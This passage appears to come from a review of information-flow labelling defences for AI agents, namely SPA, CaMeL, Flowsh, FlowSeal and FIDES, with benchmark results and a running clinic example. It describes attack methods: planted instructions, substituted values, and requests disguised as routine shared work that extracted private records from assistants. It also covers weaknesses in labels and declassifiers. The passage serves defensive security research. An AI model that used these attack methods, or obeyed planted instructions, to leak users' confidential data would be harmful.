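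Planning before reading anything stopped nearly all the attacks by itself. On AgentDojo, the labels prevented the four that remained, and the share of completed tasks fell by almost half. Most of the rejected plans used untrusted tool output as an argument to a tool that required trusted data, which is what the clinic does when it emails a time from its calendar. (In two of the successes with the checks on, SPA had in fact rejected the plan, so the benchmark's scoring may be at fault.)

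The comparison probably understates the value of labels. The attacks relied on planted instructions, which have no effect on a fixed plan even without labels, but integrity labels are most useful against planted values such as the account number. A strict integrity check would also have rejected the substituted ID that got past CaMeL in Ji and colleagues' smart home.

### Labels for shell commands

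Labels are harder to apply to agents that run shell commands, since a single command can start other programs, read hundreds of files and contact several servers. In *FLOWSH*, Kim, Trampert and colleagues (2026) built a shell that observes each command and combines the labels of every file the command opens and every server it contacts. The shell holds back file changes until the command finishes and checks each network request before sending it. Labels stay attached to files across sessions.

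Kim and colleagues used GPT-6.2 Sol and a very strong attacker, who could write the model's output once planted text reached the model. The results therefore don't depend on the model's resistance to the attack. The table covers 17 office tasks, each run three times, and 19 attacks based on them. The ideal approver rejected every action the attack had influenced and allowed everything else.

| Defence | Tasks completed, ideal approver | Approvals per completed task | Tasks completed, no approver | Attacks that succeeded, no approver |
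|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox that allows everything | 96.1% | 6.7 | 94.1% | 100% |
| Standard sandbox | 76.5% | 5.7 | 76.5% | 7.7% |
| Strict sandbox | 47.1% | 0 | 47.1% | 0% |
| Labels on the agent only | 60.8% | 1.8 | 35.3% | 0% |
| Flowsh | 88.2% | 1.2 | 58.8% | 0% |

On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 programming and system tasks, Flowsh needed 0.4 approvals per completed task, compared with 9.7 for the sandbox that allowed everything. Completed tasks took 17% to 34% longer across the two sets.

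The average for office tasks combines very different results. Without an approver, Flowsh completed all 18 runs that used only trusted data, but just 6 of the 27 that needed both untrusted and confidential data, as every booking at the clinic does. With an ideal approver, it completed 21 of those 27. Real people will make mistakes that the ideal approver didn't, and Kim and colleagues haven't tested whether information about labels helps people decide.

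Some of the blocking was unnecessary because Flowsh gives each command a single label. If a command opens a confidential file and then makes an unrelated web request, Flowsh treats the request as though it might contain the file.

### How a team's structure spreads labels

FIDES, Prudentia, SPA and Flowsh each protect a single agent. Gregory, Domico and colleagues simulated how labels spread through teams of agents, without running any language models (*The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, November 2026).

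They represented each task as a graph of tool calls, with an arrow from one call to another that needs its result. A second graph represented the system, with agents as points and a line between any two that can exchange messages. Each tool call belongs to one agent. When a call needs a result from another agent, the result travels by the shortest path, and every agent on that path takes on the result's label. Agents keep their contexts, and nothing removes a confidential label.

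For a task τ and a system *G*, the utility loss is

*L*(τ, *G*) = tool calls that introduce or run under a confidential label ÷ all tool calls

Some loss is unavoidable because the task itself needs confidential data. To separate this from the effect of the structure, the researchers compared each system with an ideal one, *G*min, which has a direct link wherever the task passes data between two agents and no other links:

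excess loss = *L*(τ, *G*) − *L*(τ, *G*min)

They used the number of links as a measure of security cost, on the grounds that somebody has to monitor each one.

Suppose the clinic adds an agent that shows free appointments on a waiting-room screen. One job now has four tool calls. The records agent looks up a chart so that the messaging agent can email the patient, and the scheduling agent searches the calendar so that the new agent can update the screen. With direct links, only the lookup and the email are confidential, a loss of 50%. If everything goes through the coordinator and the chart details go first, the free times pick up the coordinator's confidential label on their way to the screen. The loss rises to 75%, an excess of 25 percentage points. If the free times go first, there is no excess.

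Since order matters, the researchers sampled many valid orders for each task. Most experiments used 1,000 random tasks of 20 tool calls each and five agents with tools. With four sensitive calls per task, the excess loss was about 5 percentage points for a star (where a central agent relays everything), 4 for a hierarchy and 3 for a ring. A mesh, where every agent can message every other, matched the ideal. In a separate test with one sensitive call, excess loss grew with task length.

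Across nine structures, systems with higher density (the share of possible links that exist) lost less utility, with a correlation as strong as −0.96. Systems with longer average paths lost more (0.87). Nine structures are few for a correlation, but there is a simple explanation: a direct message has no intermediate agent to affect.

Adding agents also reduced the loss, because each has a separate context. But the number of links in a mesh grows roughly with the square of the number of agents, from 10 links with 5 agents to 190 with 20. In the star, ring and hierarchy, excess loss mostly rose as agents were added, even though total loss fell.

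Gregory and colleagues suggest sparser random networks as a compromise and note that one type needs 70% fewer links than a mesh on average. That average includes networks the study discarded because some agents couldn't reach the others. The five-agent example that did well had 70% of all possible links, only 30% fewer than a mesh.

Giving the sensitive tools to only a few agents reduced the loss in every structure. The reduction was largest in the ideal structure, so the excess loss of the other structures increased. The clinic already does this by letting only the records agent open charts.

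The advice about links suits the clinic less well. The clinic's network is a star, and a direct link from the records agent to the messaging agent would keep chart details out of the coordinator's context. But it would also connect the agent that holds the charts to the agent that can send them out. The study treats all links as equally undesirable, so it can't show whether this tradeoff is worthwhile.

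The loss measure is also only a proxy, since it counts a chart lookup as a loss even when a sensible policy would allow it. The researchers plan to measure real agents next. Their broader conclusion seems sound, because even the ideal structure had losses that only a way of releasing data could reduce.

### A theorem with a model inside it

*Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, September 2026) examines safe data release by testing personal assistants that hold someone's private records and deal with outsiders who want them. One defence told the assistant to verify identity and consent whenever someone requested information. The researchers defeated it by making disclosure look like routine shared work, so the assistant often didn't recognise a request. These attacks extracted 44% to 76% of the sensitive items, compared with 2% to 3% for earlier attacks.

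Their own defence, FlowSeal, has three levels. Outside destinations are at the bottom, the agent's working memory is in the middle and the sensitive records are at the top. Software intercepts every attempt to write or share content *c* to a destination *d*, and allows it only if

ℓ(*c*) ⊑ ℓ(*d*) or declassify(*c*, *d*) = SAFE

where ℓ is the level. The declassifier is a separate language model that compares the proposed text with the protected records and never sees the conversation. FlowSeal reduced leakage from the new attacks to between 0.5% and 2.3%. In a smaller test with real Gmail and Notion accounts, one of the attacks extracted 34.7% of the items when PrivacyChecker was the defence and none with FlowSeal, though this test counted only word-for-word leaks.

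Shim and colleagues prove that no write can carry content derived from a sensitive record to an outside destination unless the declassifier wrongly answers SAFE. The proof is short because every write has to pass the rule above. It depends on several assumptions:

- The agent is trustworthy, and its tools do what they are supposed to do.
- The sensitive records already have the right labels.
- The software intercepts every write and tracks which records the agent has read.

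The study also excludes prompt injection, so it doesn't establish protection against the stranger's note. Its conclusion omits the exception for the declassifier's errors and so overstates the theorem's guarantee.

The exception matters because the declassifier does much of the work. The researchers replaced it with fixed answers and tested one of the attacks.

| Declassifier | Sensitive items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
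|---|---|---|
| Always blocks | 1.3% | 0% |
| Always allows | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| Language model | 0.5% | 72.4% |

The labels ensure that a check takes place, but the system relies on a model's judgement to be usable. The harmless tasks also required no private data. When the owner was willing to consent to sharing, FlowSeal disclosed 32.7% of the items it should have, compared with 61% to 86% for the other defences, mainly because its agent asked for consent less often.

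FIDES checks its policies with ordinary deterministic software and uses a language model to plan and to read hidden text. Shim and colleagues also say, incorrectly, that FIDES leaves enforcement to a language model.

### Choosing the rules and the labels

Microsoft's *Stop prompt injection from hijacking your agent* (2026) announced in May that FIDES was available to developers as part of its Agent Framework, a toolkit for building agents. Microsoft has also added experimental labels to GitHub's Copilot command-line agent. A server can attach labels to its results through the Model Context Protocol, as GitHub's own server does. If an agent has read both a stranger's public issue and a private repository, the policy stops it from posting publicly, which would block the GitHub attack that Willison described. The Copilot version doesn't yet cover every tool, and programs that don't recognise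 the labels can ignore them.

Even with labels, somebody still has to write a policy that reflects what people want, a difficulty that *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* raises about permissions. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a user who asks an agent to comment on a software issue and then to summarise it. The second request needs different permissions, but by then the agent's context may contain untrusted text. Clearing the context would be safe, but the agent would lose its earlier work.

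Labels also can't determine when to make an exception. The clinic may legitimately send Ms Marques's chart to a specialist who isn't on the chart's list of readers. Kolluri and colleagues let users endorse untrusted text but deliberately gave them no similar way to declassify private data, because whether a disclosure is appropriate depends so much on the situation. They preferred to ask the user about each action. A receptionist who approves the referral has to judge without help from the chart's label whether the specialist is genuine.

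Wrong labels are harder to notice because the checks continue to work as designed. FIDES assumes that a user's messages are public, which would be a mistake at a clinic where receptionists type diagnoses into their requests. GitHub's server marks everything in a private repository as trusted, including text that an employee has pasted in from outside. The clinic's charts likewise count as trusted because staff typed them, including any outdated request to send results to a patient's former doctor. If the coordinator followed that request, it would be acting in a trusted context, and a policy that required only one of the two checks would allow the email.
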